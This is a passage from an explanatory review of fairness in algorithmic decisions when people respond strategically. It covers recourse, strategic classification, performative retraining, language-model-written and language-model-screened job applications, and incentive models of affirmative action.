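Without a constraint, the woman at 0.2 would get a reward of 0.20 for copying the woman at 0.5, less than the 0.30 effort required. The weak constraint raises that reward to 0.50. It also removes the middle woman's reason to improve, since her reward would now be only 0.15 for an effort of 0.40. Under the strong constraint, the woman at 0.2 is already doing nearly as well as her role model, so she stays where she is.

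People disagree about affirmative action in the same way. Supporters point to role models, while critics such as Coate and Loury worry about weaker incentives. Heidari and colleagues conclude that the only way to find out which effect is stronger is to run a simulation on the data in question. They did not measure the two effects separately, so their account of the reversal is plausible but untested.

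### How far the student results reach

All these results come from one small dataset and one round of responses. The school never retrains its model, and students' ranks are fixed before anyone changes their behavior. If many students in group A started studying 10 hours, doing so would no longer be unusual in their group, and the effort it requires would change for later students.

The model also assumes that a student's true grade depends only on the recorded features, so copying a successful student's features is always real improvement rather than gaming. The features include internet access at home, weekend drinking and being in a romantic relationship. Changing all of these to match a better student seems unlikely to bring that student's grade. Heidari and colleagues present the imitation behaviour as a simplification and call for experiments with people to check it.

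### Advice for people who are rejected

Heidari and colleagues suggest that a person could find the right role model through an explanation that lists what to change. Such an explanation is a form of recourse, one of the remedies that Chien and colleagues considered for censoring. In an example from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), a rejected applicant could get credit by reducing their credit cards from five to three or their debt from $3,250 to $1,000. If a model relies on features such as age, some people may have no recourse.

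Gupta and Nokhiz (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, made this a fairness criterion by training a model so that rejected people in each group are, on average, equally far from the cut-off. A model can fail this test even when its predictions are fair by other criteria. In an example from von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, groups A and B have the same average income, but incomes in A are twice as spread out. A bank approves everyone with an above-average income for a credit card, and these are exactly the people who should get one. It approves half of each group and makes no mistakes, so it satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But rejected people in A are, on average, further below the cut-off than those in B.

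How much further depends on the measure. For normally distributed incomes and groups of equal size, the average effort required of rejected people is as follows.

| How the cost is measured | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Income needed, in units of B's standard deviation | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Change of rank in the whole population | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Change of rank in one's own group | 0.25 | 0.25 |

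Ustun and colleagues rank people in the whole population, while Heidari and colleagues rank them within each group. Ranking within groups was meant to allow for disadvantage, but here it makes the disparity disappear even though people in A must find twice as much extra income.

### When one change causes another

Distance to a cut-off can overstate the effort needed, because changing one feature often changes others. For example, a pay rise also tends to increase a person's savings. *Fairness through Equality of Effort* (2019) therefore uses causal methods to estimate how much a legitimate variable would have to change for a person to reach a given outcome, and compares that amount across groups. *Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) estimates the effort by searching for the set of actions that requires the least of it.

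Von Kügelgen and colleagues add a test of whether an individual's recourse would have taken the same effort had they belonged to another group. They tried it on census data, with a classifier that did not use sex, age or nationality. The largest difference was for an older woman from outside the United States who worked 25 hours a week without pay. The easiest change the researchers found for her was to work 92 hours a week, with an effort score of 67. For her modelled counterpart, an older American man, it was to get a professional degree, with a score of 5.5.

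The advice to the woman is absurd, which is useful to know about a classifier, but the size of the gap is less informative. The case study measures effort as the plain distance between old and new values, so 67 extra hours of work count as 67, while several extra levels of education count as 5.5. It also relies on an assumed causal diagram and covers ten rejected people from each of eight groups.

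In the example with unequal spreads, the bank could make recourse perfectly equal only by approving everyone or no one, which would make the classifier useless. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest subsidizing the poorest people in group A instead, which brings them closer to the cut-off without changing any decision. This moves the cost from the bank to whoever pays the subsidy. Heidari and colleagues likewise mention policies that make qualifications easier to acquire before anyone is judged, but leave them to future work.

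### Who needs the advice in the first place

Average cost per rejected person leaves out how many people are rejected. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants in each group and rejects 500 in A and 100 in B, and every rejected person needs 4 units of effort to be approved. By the usual measure the groups are equal. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, instead average over the whole group:

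expected cost = average cost for rejected people × rejection rate

This gives 2 for group A and 0.4 for group B.

Some of the rejected people were qualified all along and must now make an effort to correct the bank's mistake. Their share of the cost is called the social burden:

social burden = average cost for qualified people who were rejected × (1 − true positive rate)

If the bank approves 75% of the qualified applicants in A and 95% in B, the burden is 1 in A and 0.2 in B. Equal opportunity would make these approval rates equal, but the burdens could still differ, because rejected qualified applicants may be further from the cut-off in one group.

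Barrainkua and colleagues take a Rawlsian approach, training classifiers to reduce the burden where it is greatest. Their method doesn't require data on group membership, and on real datasets it reduced the burden for every group without lowering overall accuracy. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) adds the conditions that similar shares of each group should be able to succeed by following the advice and that both groups should have the same number of workable options.

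### Can good advice separate the groups?

Groups can become segregated even when a rule demands equal effort from each. *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation* (Gao and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends Heidari and colleagues' analysis to recourse, using the same three dimensions of segregation. In one of its examples, a bank tells rejected men to raise their credit scores and rejected women to get more education, because these are the easiest changes for each group. Everyone who follows the advice gets a loan, but men and women now qualify in different ways. An economic downturn that makes credit scores hard to raise would therefore shut out only the men.

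They tested existing methods on data about credit, law students and criminal defendants, and found that the methods often increased segregation. Their own "balanced" methods direct people towards features common among successful members of both groups. These are some of the results for men and women in a German credit dataset of 1,000 people.

| Type of advice | Atkinson index | Average cost | People left without working advice |
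|---|---|---|---|
| None (original population) | 0.179 | – | – |
| Smallest change | 0.197 | 0.51 | 99% |
| Realistic change | 0.234 | 1.10 | 0.1% |
| Balanced, first version | 0.173 | 1.24 | 0.1% |
| Balanced, second version | 0.104 | 1.49 | 34% |

The evidence for a remedy is weaker here than the evidence of harm. The balanced method that worked for nearly everyone lowered the index only slightly, though it brought men and women noticeably closer on the clustering measure. The method that lowered the index a lot failed for a third of the people. On a larger credit dataset, every method changed the index by less than 0.004. Gao and Lakkaraju also assume that everyone follows the advice, which they describe as the worst case for segregation.

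In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Yetukuri and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that advice should steer people towards successful examples from their own group, who are also easier to copy in Heidari and colleagues' model. A bank that mainly wants rejected applicants to succeed soon has reason to follow this recommendation, but one that worries more about men and women depending on different qualifications in ten years has reason to prefer balanced advice and accept that some applicants will have to work harder.

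### Effort that people have already made

All of these measures concern future effort. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, argue that fairness should also take account of past effort, since two people with identical CVs may have put in very different amounts of work. They object that the distance to a better decision changes whenever the decision-maker changes its model, while a person's effort does not. The objection applies only partly to Heidari and colleagues. The change of features a person needs to make does depend on the model, but their formula gives the same effort for a given change under every model.

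Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 149 American graduates each compared people by either their annual incomes or their annual arrests over four years. Participants rated how different two people were in their trends, in their totals and overall. The overall ratings correlated more strongly with differences in trend (0.79 for income and 0.71 for arrests) than with differences in totals (0.65 and 0.50). Trends also mattered more than totals when participants assigned risk scores they considered fair.

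This supports counting a person's progress as well as their current position, but it doesn't test whether people copy role models or whether rank is a good measure of effort. It also supports only part of Nguyen and colleagues' formula, which multiplies a score for a person's trend by a measure of childhood disadvantage. The participants saw only incomes or arrests, so their answers give no evidence about adjusting for disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues had no data on individual childhoods, so they used race as a stand-in, based on national child poverty rates of 39% for Black children and 13% for white children. A Black person therefore gets three times the effort score of a white person with the same income history, even if the white person grew up poor and the Black person did not.

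## Who pays when people game the rule?

Much of the harm falls on qualified people, especially those who find it hard to game the rule. Unlike the students in Heidari and colleagues' model, people who game a rule can raise their measured scores without becoming more qualified. A decision-maker that expects this will raise its cut-off, and people who already deserved to be accepted must meet the higher cut-off too.

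### A game with two moves

Researchers call this strategic classification. The decision-maker moves first by publishing a rule. Each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth at least the money and effort the change takes. The decision-maker knows how people will respond, so it picks the rule that will work best after they respond. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

If everyone can game the rule to add up to 0.2 to their score, the decision-maker can raise its cut-off by 0.2 and still accept exactly the people it wanted. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) studied what happens when gaming is easier for one group than another. Their main example is the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where wealthier students can pay for coaching that raises their scores without preparing them any better for college.

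Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and everyone with a score of 0.5 or more is qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each person. Raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B, so members of A will raise their scores by up to 0.2 and members of B by only up to 0.1.

| Cut-off | Unqualified people accepted (A / B) | Qualified people rejected (A / B) |
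|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 / 10 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.65 | 5 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| 0.70 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 |

A cut-off of 0.7 is perfect for group A, because everyone in A with a true score of at least 0.5 can reach it and nobody below 0.5 can. But it excludes the ten qualified people in group B whose true scores are between 0.5 and 0.6. A cut-off of 0.6 is perfect for B but lets in ten unqualified members of A.

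A sensible decision-maker keeps the cutoff between 0.6 and 0.7. A lower cutoff accepts more unqualified people but no more qualified ones, and a higher cutoff rejects more qualified people but no more unqualified ones. Within this range, every mistake either benefits someone in group A or hurts someone in group B. Hu and colleagues prove that this holds however the decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error, and also for several features at once if costs are linear. In the example, every cutoff in the range produces ten mistakes in total. A bank that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan would choose 0.7, where all ten mistakes hurt people in group B.

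Separate cut-offs of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B would remove every error, but the model excludes them because the law often forbids using group membership in this way. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) gives algorithms that apply one rule to all groups and make the highest group error rate as low as possible. In this example, the rule is a cut-off of 0.65, which produces five errors in each group. The error rates are equal, but the errors in A benefit unqualified people, while the errors in B turn away qualified people.

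### Paying to stay in place

The table leaves out a burden on people the decision-maker accepts. With a cut-off of 0.5, no qualified person has to game their score. At 0.7, the 20 members of A between 0.5 and 0.7 and the 10 members of B between 0.6 and 0.7 have to game their scores to get what they were already qualified for. A woman in B with a score of 0.61 gives up 0.9 to obtain a benefit of 1.

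This average cost to qualified people is the social burden, which Barrainkua and colleagues measured for recourse. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, by Milli and colleagues, introduced the idea. The measure also counts people who decide that acceptance isn't worth the cost. With a cut-off of 0.6, the burden is 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B. At 0.7, both burdens quadruple, to 0.20 and 0.40, and so does the gap between them.

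Milli and colleagues prove that any cut-off more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also increases the social burden. In the example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 reduces the errors from 30 to 10, which may justify the added burden. Raising it again to 0.7 quadruples the burden but leaves the number of errors the same, so a decision-maker that considers only accuracy has no reason to prefer 0.6 to 0.7.

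Raising the cut-off also widens the gap in burden when gaming is equally hard for everyone but qualified people in one group start with lower scores. In the FICO data, Black borrowers who repaid had lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so Milli and colleagues calculate that raising the cut-off would add more to the burden on Black borrowers than to the burden on white borrowers. However, they assume how hard it is to gain a point, and the data contain no record of anyone gaming a score.

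They recommend a cut-off between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate once people game it. Their best example is an aid organisation after a disaster. The people who most need help may be the least able to change how they look on paper, so a strict cut-off would be cruel, but a lax one would let others use up scarce aid.

### A subsidy that helps only the decision-maker

If high costs hold group B back, paying part of them to help the group can still leave everyone in both groups worse off or no better off.

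Suppose the cut-off in the example is 0.6 and the decision-maker offers to pay half of B's costs. Members of B can now add 0.2 to their scores, like members of A. The decision-maker can therefore raise the cut-off to 0.7 and make no errors, which is worthwhile if ten errors cost it more than the subsidy does. A member of B with a score of 0.55 used to spend 0.5 to reach the cut-off and now spends 0.75, even with the subsidy. A member with a score of 0.65 used to spend nothing and now spends 0.25. Members of A also pay more, or lose a place they had.

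The harm comes entirely from the higher cut-off. If the cut-off had been 0.7 from the start, the same subsidy would have halved costs for the members of B who already got in, and the ten whom the rule wrongly excluded would have got in too.

Hu and colleagues find the same result in a case where the decision-maker chooses both the cut-off and the subsidy to suit itself. The decision-maker pays about 44% of B's costs and raises the cut-off from 0.40 to 0.55. It classified everyone in B correctly before the subsidy, but afterwards it rejects some qualified members of B. Hu and colleagues also prove that in some cases both groups and the decision-maker would all prefer a world where nobody could game the score. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. A decision-maker who offers a subsidy can avoid the problem by promising not to classify people more strictly once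 it begins. *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems* (2022) instead studies how a subsidy for real improvement can raise skills and affect the differences between groups.

### When the fairer rule ends up less fair

Gaming can undo fairness even when everyone finds it equally hard to game the rule. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) compares the most accurate classifier with one trained to treat groups more equally. Neither may use group membership when making decisions. Once people game the classifiers, the fair one can produce a larger gap between groups than the most accurate one.

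Suppose the most accurate cut-off is 0.6. These are the shares of two groups with true scores above various levels.

| True score of at least | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| 0.6 | 45% | 25% | 20 points |
| 0.7 | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

If nobody games the rule, raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.7 reduces the gap in selection rates between groups A and B from 20 points to 5, because most of the people with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 are in group A. If everyone can add 0.2 to their score, a cut-off of 0.6 accepts everyone with a true score of at least 0.4, and the gap is 15 points. A cut-off of 0.7 accepts everyone with a true score of at least 0.5, and the gap is 30 points. The people whom the fairer cut-off excluded can now get back in, but many members of group B have true scores just below 0.5 and are rejected.

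Whether the fair rule stays fairer depends on how much people can game. If they could add only 0.1, the gaps would be 30 points under the ordinary rule and 20 under the fair one. Estornell and colleagues prove for a single score, under mild conditions, that the fair rule becomes the less fair one for some range of gaming ability if and only if it has the higher cut-off. This tends to happen when the advantaged group has many members just above the ordinary cut-off, because a small increase then rejects many of them and narrows the gap. A fair rule that narrows the gap by accepting more people avoids this reversal.

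The stricter rule can also become the more accurate one, because it is harder to game. An institution might therefore be satisfied with a rule that is no longer fair.

In experiments with several features, reversals were common in data on law students and on crime in American communities, across different classifiers and fairness criteria. They were rare in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The researchers calculated how people would game the rules instead of observing them do it, so the results show how often reversals could occur with these data, not that one has occurred under a real rule.

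*Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) describes a dilemma in which publishing the fairness constraint risks the reversal, but keeping it secret means qualified people are rejected.

### Does a fairness rule encourage gaming?

Who is harmed depends on where the cut-offs were before. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, consider a kind of cheating whose result is uncertain, such as paying a qualified person to sit an exam in the cheater's place. The cost is fixed, and the benefit is the difference between the stand-in's chance of passing and the cheater's own.

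| Cut-off | Unqualified person's chance | Stand-in's chance | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Medium | 30% | 80% | 50 points |
| High | 2% | 15% | 13 points |

Cheating is most attractive when the cut-off is medium. With a low cut-off, most people would pass without help, and with a high one, even the stand-in will probably fail. Suppose demographic parity makes a university lower its cut-off for group B. More members of B will cheat if the cut-off falls from high to medium, but fewer will if it falls from medium to low. The same reasoning applies in reverse to A, whose cut-off may rise.

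Anticipating the cheating can also increase inequality before anyone imposes a fairness rule. Zhang and colleagues show that the decision-maker wants to move its cut-offs away from the middle, so it accepts more people from a group if it would gain by accepting everyone in it, and fewer if it would lose. The gap can widen if A is the first kind of group and B is the second. If both are the second kind, anticipating the cheating can narrow the gap or even reverse it.

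These models treat every response as gaming. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) finds that when people can also improve, a fairness constraint can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to do so, especially if the firm ignores how people will respond.

### Retraining on gamed data

Many institutions retrain their model on new data only after they notice that it has become less accurate. An example in *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also lead to a strict cut-off.

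Group A makes up 70% of the population. True scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people with a true score of at least 0.5 are qualified. Members of A respond to any cut-off by adding a fifth of it to their true scores, while members of B add a hundredth of it. With a cut-off of 0.5, the qualified members of A end up with scores of 0.6 or more. The most accurate common cut-off is then 0.6, because A is the larger group. Members of A respond by adding 0.12, so the next cut-off is 0.62. The cut-off θ approaches 0.625, the solution of 0.5 + 0.2θ = θ.

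| Cut-off | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 90.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.600 | 98.0% | 90.6% |
| 0.620 | 99.6% | 88.6% |
| 0.625 | 100% | 88.1% |

The last row is a performatively stable state, because retraining produces the same cut-off. Almost an eighth of group B are qualified people whom the model now rejects, although members of B have hardly changed their scores. If B were the 70% majority, the cut-off would settle at about 0.505, and the model would err by accepting unqualified members of A.

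The example gives the decision-maker one advantage by assuming that retraining uses everyone's true qualifications, including those of rejected people, which selective labels would hide.

Jin and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining can drive a group out of the system, by the same mechanism that drove away the speech recogniser's smaller group of users. They also examine standard remedies, including a form of the robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues used. The 2024 version of the paper describes a case in which two groups need opposite settings of a model. Each round of robust training favours the group that is worse off, which then grows, so the next round favours the other group. The groups' shares swing between 40% and 60% forever. I'd call this a problem of stability more than of fairness, because neither group stays behind, but few institutions would want to run such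 a system.

Their alternative adds a penalty based on the square of each group's loss, so that a badly served group counts for more. Retraining then stabilizes if people respond mildly enough to the model, and a stronger penalty requires milder responses. The proof that a stronger penalty leaves a smaller gap between groups covers only people who leave, not people who game their scores. But in a simulation with credit records and invented responses of both kinds, the gaps between two age groups were smaller.

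### Applications written with language models

A good cover letter used to take time and skill, so it was some evidence of the applicant's ability. Language models have made such letters easy to produce. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when employers also use language models to read the letters. Unequal access to good models then makes gaming the rule harder for some applicants than for others.

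The study paired each of ten job advertisements with 50 real CVs, half of them strong matches and half moderate ones. Eleven models each wrote a letter for every candidate. Nine were commercial models accessed over the internet, and two were small models that people can run free on a laptop. The nine commercial models then scored the applications from 1 to 10.

When the screeners saw only the letters, those written by Llama-3.1-8B, one of the free models, scored 0.53 points below average, and those written by the commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 above. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points, which is small next to the average difference of 2.25 between strong and moderate candidates on CVs alone. But small differences matter near a cut-off. In the worst pairing, the choice of writing model alone put about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates behind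 weaker ones.

Some screeners also favored their own writing. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues in which candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted. Unlike in the strategic models, the rule here isn't published, and an applicant usually can't know which model the employer uses. This part of the penalty is therefore closer to bad luck than to greater difficulty in gaming the rule.

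The study is better evidence about screening models than about social groups. It measured a candidate's quality by how closely the CV's text matched the advertisement, and it didn't examine who uses which model. Its free option may also be weaker than what people without a subscription can use, since commercial chatbots often have a limited free version. An employer can reduce the problem by testing screeners before choosing one. When CVs were included, the rankings of the most biased screener depended more than twice as much on the writing model as those of the least biased.

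Even with equal access, applicants who could write an excellent letter unaided lose their advantage when everyone can produce one. Pagan and colleagues report that *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Galdin and Silbert's study of the job site Freelancer.com, found that high-ability workers were hired 19% less often as a result. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) also finds that letters have become less informative, but no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. The two results are compatible because able workers can lose jobs to others while the total number of hires stays the same. The second study warns that the loss of information could do more damage in labour markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives to the letter.

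## When do decisions encourage people to become qualified?

They do so when becoming qualified greatly improves a person's chance of selection. Investing in a qualification, for example by taking a course, is worthwhile if it costs less than

incentive = prize × (chance of selection if qualified − chance if unqualified)

Suppose the prize is a job worth $10,000 more than the alternative, and an employer has three possible rules.

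| Rule | Chance if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Incentive to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40% | 10% | $3,000 |
| Middle | 90% | 50% | $4,000 |
| Lenient | 95% | 85% | $1,000 |

A woman whose course would cost $2,000 takes it under the strict and middle rules. She doesn't take it under the lenient rule, which gives her the best chance of a job, because she would probably be hired without the course. The strict rule gives less incentive than the middle one because it also turns away most qualified people.

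### Expectations that confirm themselves

In Coate and Loury's model, an employer sees an applicant's group and a noisy sign of ability, such as interview performance, but not whether the applicant is qualified. The employer therefore relies partly on how qualified it expects members of that group to be.

An invented example shows how this can keep a group's qualification rate low. Suppose 60% of people train when the incentive is $4,000 and 30% when it is $3,000. The employer gains 1 from each qualified person it hires and loses 1 from each unqualified one. If it expects 60% of a group to be qualified, it gains the most by using the middle rule, 0.34 per applicant. That rule creates an incentive of $4,000, so 60% train. If it expects 30%, it would lose 0.08 per applicant under the middle rule but gain 0.05 under the strict rule. The strict rule creates an incentive of $3,000, so 30% train.

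Both expectations prove correct, even for two groups with the same abilities and training costs.

A single large employer could escape by using the middle rule for the group it distrusts. It would earn 0.13 less per applicant in the first round and 0.29 more in every later one. A small employer can't do this, because people consider the whole job market when deciding whether to train.

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) generalises the result to many kinds of data and selection rules. An employer hires nobody from a group if it expects almost none of them to be qualified, and everybody if it expects them all to be, so training brings no advantage in either case. The incentive to train is therefore strongest somewhere in between. If expecting a certain share of a group to be qualified would lead an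 even larger share to train, the group has at least two equilibria in which some people are qualified.

### Why a quota can help or backfire

Suppose group B is in the good equilibrium and group A is in the bad one. The employer hires 74% of B and 19% of A, and a new law requires equal hiring rates. If A is less than about a quarter of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to hire more of A and keep hiring 74% of B.

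The middle rule would hire only 62% of A, since 30% of A is qualified. To reach 74%, the employer must use the lenient rule for nearly half of A's applicants, chosen at random. This lowers A's incentive to train from $3,000 to about $2,600. Fewer people train, so the employer has to be even more lenient. If training falls in proportion to the incentive, the process ends with about 25% of A qualified, fewer than before the law. The groups now have equal hiring rates, but the employer still correctly believes that A is less qualified.

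A lower target would have worked. If the law had required the employer to hire 62% of A, the employer would have used the middle rule for everyone. The incentive would have risen to $4,000, and 60% of A would have trained. The employer would then have hired 74% of A by choice, and the law could have lapsed.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot call the good outcome of a quota benign and the bad one patronising. The outcome is benign if the hiring rule that fills the quota widens the difference between a qualified and an unqualified person's chances of being hired, and enough people train in response for the employer to keep that rule voluntarily. The outcome is patronising if the employer can fill the quota only by hiring people almost regardless of qualification, because the difference then narrows and the stereotype survives.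 This is more likely when the initial gap between the groups is larger.

*Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* finds that stereotypes rooted in social inequality can also persist when a university ignores group membership and uses the same standard for everyone. Removing them would require holding disadvantaged students to a higher standard, which would be a perverse remedy for inequality.

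### Parity only at the entrance

Hu and Chen's temporary parity requirement avoids the patronising outcome partly because entry-level employers in their model can see how much education each applicant has. These employers set a separate minimum level of education for each group so that they hire the same fraction of both. Applicants below their group's minimum have no chance of being hired, so even a lower minimum gives people a strong reason to reach it.

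Education costs more for a group with a poor reputation, such as group A, so a single education requirement would exclude some of its able members. Separate requirements admit equally able workers from both groups. However, fewer of the workers admitted under the lower requirement may be qualified, because they have less education on average.

The proof that the groups converge has two steps. Suppose 60% of B's new workers are qualified and 40% of A's, and that a qualified worker does good work 78% of the time and an unqualified one 48%. Then 66% of B's workers and 60% of A's do good work, so a 20-point gap in qualifications becomes a 6-point gap in work records. These records form the groups' reputations. If a 6-point gap in reputation produces at most a 6-point gap in the next generation's qualifications, the gap keeps shrinking and eventually disappears.

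The first step depends on the groups having the same spread of ability and facing the same wages. The second is less secure because Hu and Chen infer it from proportional hiring, which alone doesn't limit how strongly reputation affects education costs. If a 6-point gap in reputation led to a 25-point gap in qualifications, the next gap in work records would be 7.5 points, and the groups would move apart.

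Hu and Chen also show that parity can leave some workers better off and none worse off than hiring without it. This holds only if employers still want more skilled workers at the highest wage they will pay. Otherwise, the extra skilled workers push wages down. The result also covers only the permanent jobs that follow entry-level ones. Under parity, some members of B who would never have got a permanent job lose an entry-level job and its wage.

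### Equal error rates and equal incentives

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies a court that cares only about how people respond to its decisions and wants to minimize crime. People compare what they would gain from a crime with their legal opportunities, which may differ by group. The court can influence them only through the difference between a guilty and an innocent person's chance of conviction. This is the same quantity as in the training example, except that here it discourages crime.

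Suppose there is strong evidence against 50% of guilty people and 10% of innocent people, and weaker evidence against another 30% of guilty people and 20% of innocent people. Convicting only on strong evidence makes the conviction rate 40 points higher for guilty people than for innocent people. Convicting on weaker evidence as well raises the difference to 50 points, because guilty people are also more likely to leave weaker evidence. Convicting everyone reduces it to zero. The best rule is therefore to convict on any evidence that a guilty person is more likely to leave than an innocent one.

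This rule doesn't depend on a group's crime rate, so the court applies it to everyone. The chance of convicting an innocent person is then the same in both groups, and so is the chance of convicting a guilty person. Equal error rates follow from the aim of reducing crime, even though the court has no separate preference for fairness.

A court that wanted the most accurate verdicts would instead take a group's crime rate into account. In a group where half the people commit the crime, 60% of those with some evidence against them are guilty, so the court would convict them. In a group where a fifth of people commit it, only 27% of those with the same evidence against them are guilty, so the court would acquit them. This rule would discourage crime less in the second group. Jung and colleagues object that a group's crime rate is outside any one member's control, so using it to decide cases only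 distorts people's incentives.

Equal incentives don't guarantee equal crime rates, because one group may still have worse legal opportunities. Minimizing crime is also a narrow aim, because it ignores the harm of wrongful convictions. In this example, the rule that minimizes crime convicts 30% of innocent people. The argument is easier to accept for jobs or loans, where the corresponding aim is to get as many people as possible to qualify.

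Jung and colleagues' result needs three conditions:

- People respond rationally to their chances.
- The decision-maker sees evidence about each group equally often. If police examine 40% of one group and 20% of another, the same court rule discourages crime twice as strongly in the first.
- The evidence is equally informative about both groups.

The last condition matters most for tests and interviews. If evidence is clearer for one group, a decision-maker can equalize incentives only by deliberately weakening its rule for that group. For normally distributed evidence, Jung and colleagues prove that equalizing incentives this way leads to more crime than equalizing either error rate. They suggest treating unequal error rates as a sign of problems in how the evidence was gathered, which a constraint on the final decision would not fix.

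### When one test suits only one group

Liu, Wilson and colleagues start from groups that a test measures differently. In a simple example based on their formulas, scores run from 0 to 100. In group A, qualified people's scores are spread evenly from 60 to 100 and unqualified people's from 0 to 60. In group B, the dividing line is 80. The groups are equal in size, a job is worth $4,000, and training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. If the employer could identify every qualified person, 40% of each group would train.

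The employer must use one cut-off for both groups, and it gains as much from hiring a qualified person as it loses from hiring an unqualified one. There are three equilibria.

| Common cut-off | Qualified in A | Qualified in B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| 67 | 33% | 33% | No |
| 80 | 20% | 40% | Yes |

With a cut-off of 80, the employer rejects half of A's qualified people, so people in A have an incentive of only $2,000 to train, and 20% do. Few people in A are then qualified, so the employer has little reason to lower the cut-off. The equal outcome is unstable because a small change in either group's qualification rate moves the employer towards one of the other cut-offs.

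In a second example with several features, the employer earns more in either unequal equilibrium than in the equal one, so it has no reason to preserve equality. If an unqualified hire costs the employer more than a qualified one brings in, that example has no stable equilibrium, and the employer alternates between the two groups' preferred rules.

Separate cut-offs of 60 and 80 would solve the problem here, since 40% of each group would train. But this works only if the test perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people within each group. Otherwise, a group with few qualified members can get a stricter cut-off and fall into Coate and Loury's trap. For example, when Liu and colleagues applied their model to the FICO data with evenly spread training costs, separate rules raised the qualification rate for white and Asian people and lowered it for Black and Hispanic people, though by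 less than 3 percentage points. The effects were much larger under some other assumed costs.

The model also assumes that people can choose to become qualified. Liu and colleagues give the counterexample of a good business owner who defaults on a loan because of an economic shock. The model further assumes that people know their chances, but in practice they may judge them from the few role models they can see.

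### Keeping acceptance within reach

A person far below the cut-off may not try to reach it. *Equal Improvability* (2022) proposes that the same share of rejected people in each group should be able to gain acceptance with limited effort. The effort must go into changes that really improve the outcome, such as a higher salary for a loan applicant.

Suppose a bank has 200 applicants from each group. It rejects 100 from A and 50 from B, and in each group 20 of those rejected could succeed next year with a manageable effort. Those 20 are 20% of the rejected people in A but 40% in B, so the rule fails the test. A version of Heidari and colleagues' bounded-effort measure would show no difference, since 20 people are 10% of each whole group. A rule can satisfy both the test and this measure only if it also satisfies demographic parity. The test's result hardly changes if one rejected person is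 extremely far from the cut-off, whereas the average distance to the cut-off, which Gupta and Nokhiz equalise, can change a lot.

Training a classifier to meet the criterion reduced accuracy only slightly. On census data about income, the most accurate of the three proposed methods reduced the disparity from 3.1 to 0.6 percentage points, while the error rate rose from 18.4% to 19.3%.

The paper also simulates repeated rounds in which rejected people improve and the decision-maker then updates its cut-offs. Across four starting populations, equal improvability brought the groups' score distributions together faster than demographic parity, bounded effort or equal recourse did.

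That simulation favours the new criterion because it is built on the assumption that people closer to the cut-off improve more. The assumed gains are also implausibly large near the cut-off. A rejected person at distance d from the cut-off gains 1/(d + 0.25)², which is 0.64 at a distance of 1 but approaches 16 just below the cut-off. The groups' standard deviations start between 0.5 and 2, so someone who narrowly misses acceptance jumps far beyond almost everyone else. It is somewhat reassuring that the paper reports that equal improvability also helped under a different model of effort, but neither model uses observations of what rejected people do.

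### Can conflicting fairness criteria become compatible?

On fixed data, a decision-maker usually has to choose between fairness criteria. Suppose 25% of group A and 50% of group B are qualified, and the decision-maker selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in each group. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but it selects 35% of A and 50% of B, which violates demographic parity. It also violates sufficiency, which requires that selected people be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group, and likewise for rejected people. Of the people it selects, 57% are qualified in A and 80% in B.

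If half of A became qualified, the same rule would satisfy all three criteria. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) examines whether a decision-maker can bring about such a change in qualifications while satisfying these criteria in the long run.

When an employer uses one score and one cut-off per group, equal error rates require the same cut-off for both groups, which gives them the same reward for training. If group A starts with lower skills or has higher training costs, it stays behind. To help A catch up, the employer would need to give it a stronger incentive, which would make the error rates unequal.

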